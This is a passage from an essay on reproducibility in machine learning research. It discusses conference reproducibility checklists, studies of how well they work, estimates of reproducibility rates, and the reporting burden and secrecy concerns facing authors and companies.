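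The sample is small, and the teams that shared code may also have been more careful. The results table lists one of the six successes as a failure, and counting it that way would lower the success rate from 86 to 71 per cent. None of the papers involved language models of today's size, which can take far more than 40 hours of someone's time to rerun. Even so, the result supports publishing untidy code and the processed dataset rather than waiting to clean them up.

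Prose is still necessary because files rarely record why a team made a choice or which run produced which number. Readers can also find mistakes by comparing the two, as Huang and colleagues did when they found that OpenAI's paper and code differed on the reward model's starting weights.

### Whether checklists improve reproducibility

NeurIPS first used a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and later combined it with questions on ethics and documentation (NeurIPS, 2021). At first, only 34 per cent of reviewers found the answers useful for evaluating a submission, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). At two language-processing conferences in 2021, 17 per cent of reviewers called their checklist very useful and 60 per cent somewhat useful.

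Magnusson and colleagues analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences. Authors reported eight of ten items more often than in the 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues had checked by hand. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because it sets authors' own answers against a manual check. Reporting hardly changed between the 2020 and 2021 conferences.

Some authors seem to have filled in the form without considering each item. At each conference, between 4.5 and 7.3 per cent of submissions were marked Yes on every item. These were accepted less often than average, although submissions with more Yes answers were otherwise accepted more often. Magnusson and colleagues also cite a check at NeurIPS 2019, where authors claimed to provide code for 38.8 per cent of submissions but reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7 per cent.

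Coakley and colleagues avoided self-reports by using language models to extract information from 56,800 papers at five conferences between 2014 and 2024. They conclude that documentation was already improving before checklists were introduced, which is clearly right for code. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code rose by 5.0 percentage points per year before the checklist and 4.9 per year afterwards.

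Their figures for hardware look different. The share of NeurIPS papers that specified it rose by 0.8 points a year from 2014 to 2018 and by 11.7 points a year from 2019 to 2024. At ICLR, which introduced only an optional reproducibility statement in 2022, the yearly increase changed from 1.6 to 2.2 points. This pattern would fit the compute question having prompted authors to report hardware they had previously left out, but it doesn't prove it, because each trend rests on a few yearly values, the periods differ, and authors choose where to submit.

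Better reporting is also not the same as more reproducible results. Coakley and colleagues estimate that reproducibility rose from 28 to 64 per cent over the decade, but they did not rerun any experiments. They took the success rates of 86 and 33 per cent from Gundersen and colleagues and applied them to the shares of papers with open code and data. For 2024, the calculation is

$$0.86\times64\%+0.33\times27\%\approx64\%$$

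where 64 per cent of papers shared both and 27 per cent shared only data. With a success rate of 71 per cent instead of 86, the result would be 55 per cent. The estimate for a whole field thus depends heavily on seven old papers. Testing whether checklists improve reproducibility would require rerunning papers from before and after their introduction, or from conferences with and without them.

### Burden, secrecy and misplaced trust

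A team that records its runs from the start can fill in a table like the one above with little work, because most entries come from the configuration and the log. Reconstructing GPU-hours afterwards may be impossible, as with the cluster that kept no record. Magnusson and colleagues suggest letting authors submit checklists, appendices and code a week after the main deadline, which would help teams that finish experiments at the last minute.

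Running more experiments takes the most compute, but a reporting standard need not require it. In the invented example, using three final seeds instead of one takes an extra 28.8 GPU-hours. Reporting that only one seed was used takes no extra compute and still warns readers to be cautious about small margins.

Companies have a stronger reason to leave entries blank. The NeurIPS guidelines allow them to withhold proprietary code, and total compute can reveal what a model cost. But a length limit, a truncation rule or the number of trials per method reveals little. A company that wants to hide its absolute compute could publish the ratio between methods, for instance that a SimPO run took 0.8 times the GPU-hours of a DPO run on the same machines. That would be enough to judge whether the comparison was fair, though not to plan a rerun.

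Readers can also trust a completed table too much. Li published code, configurations, seeds and total GPU-hours, but the seeds were never passed to the software that shuffled the data. Teams affected by the DeepSpeed fault could have reported an effective batch size of 64 that matched their configuration but was wrong in practice. In both cases, the account accurately described what the team had set up, and someone found the fault only by examining the results or running other software.

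Conferences can reduce this risk by distinguishing what authors declare from what others have checked. NAACL 2022 gave papers a badge after verifying that their code was available, and 24.3 per cent of papers took part. The badge shows that the code exists, but someone still has to run it to reproduce a result.
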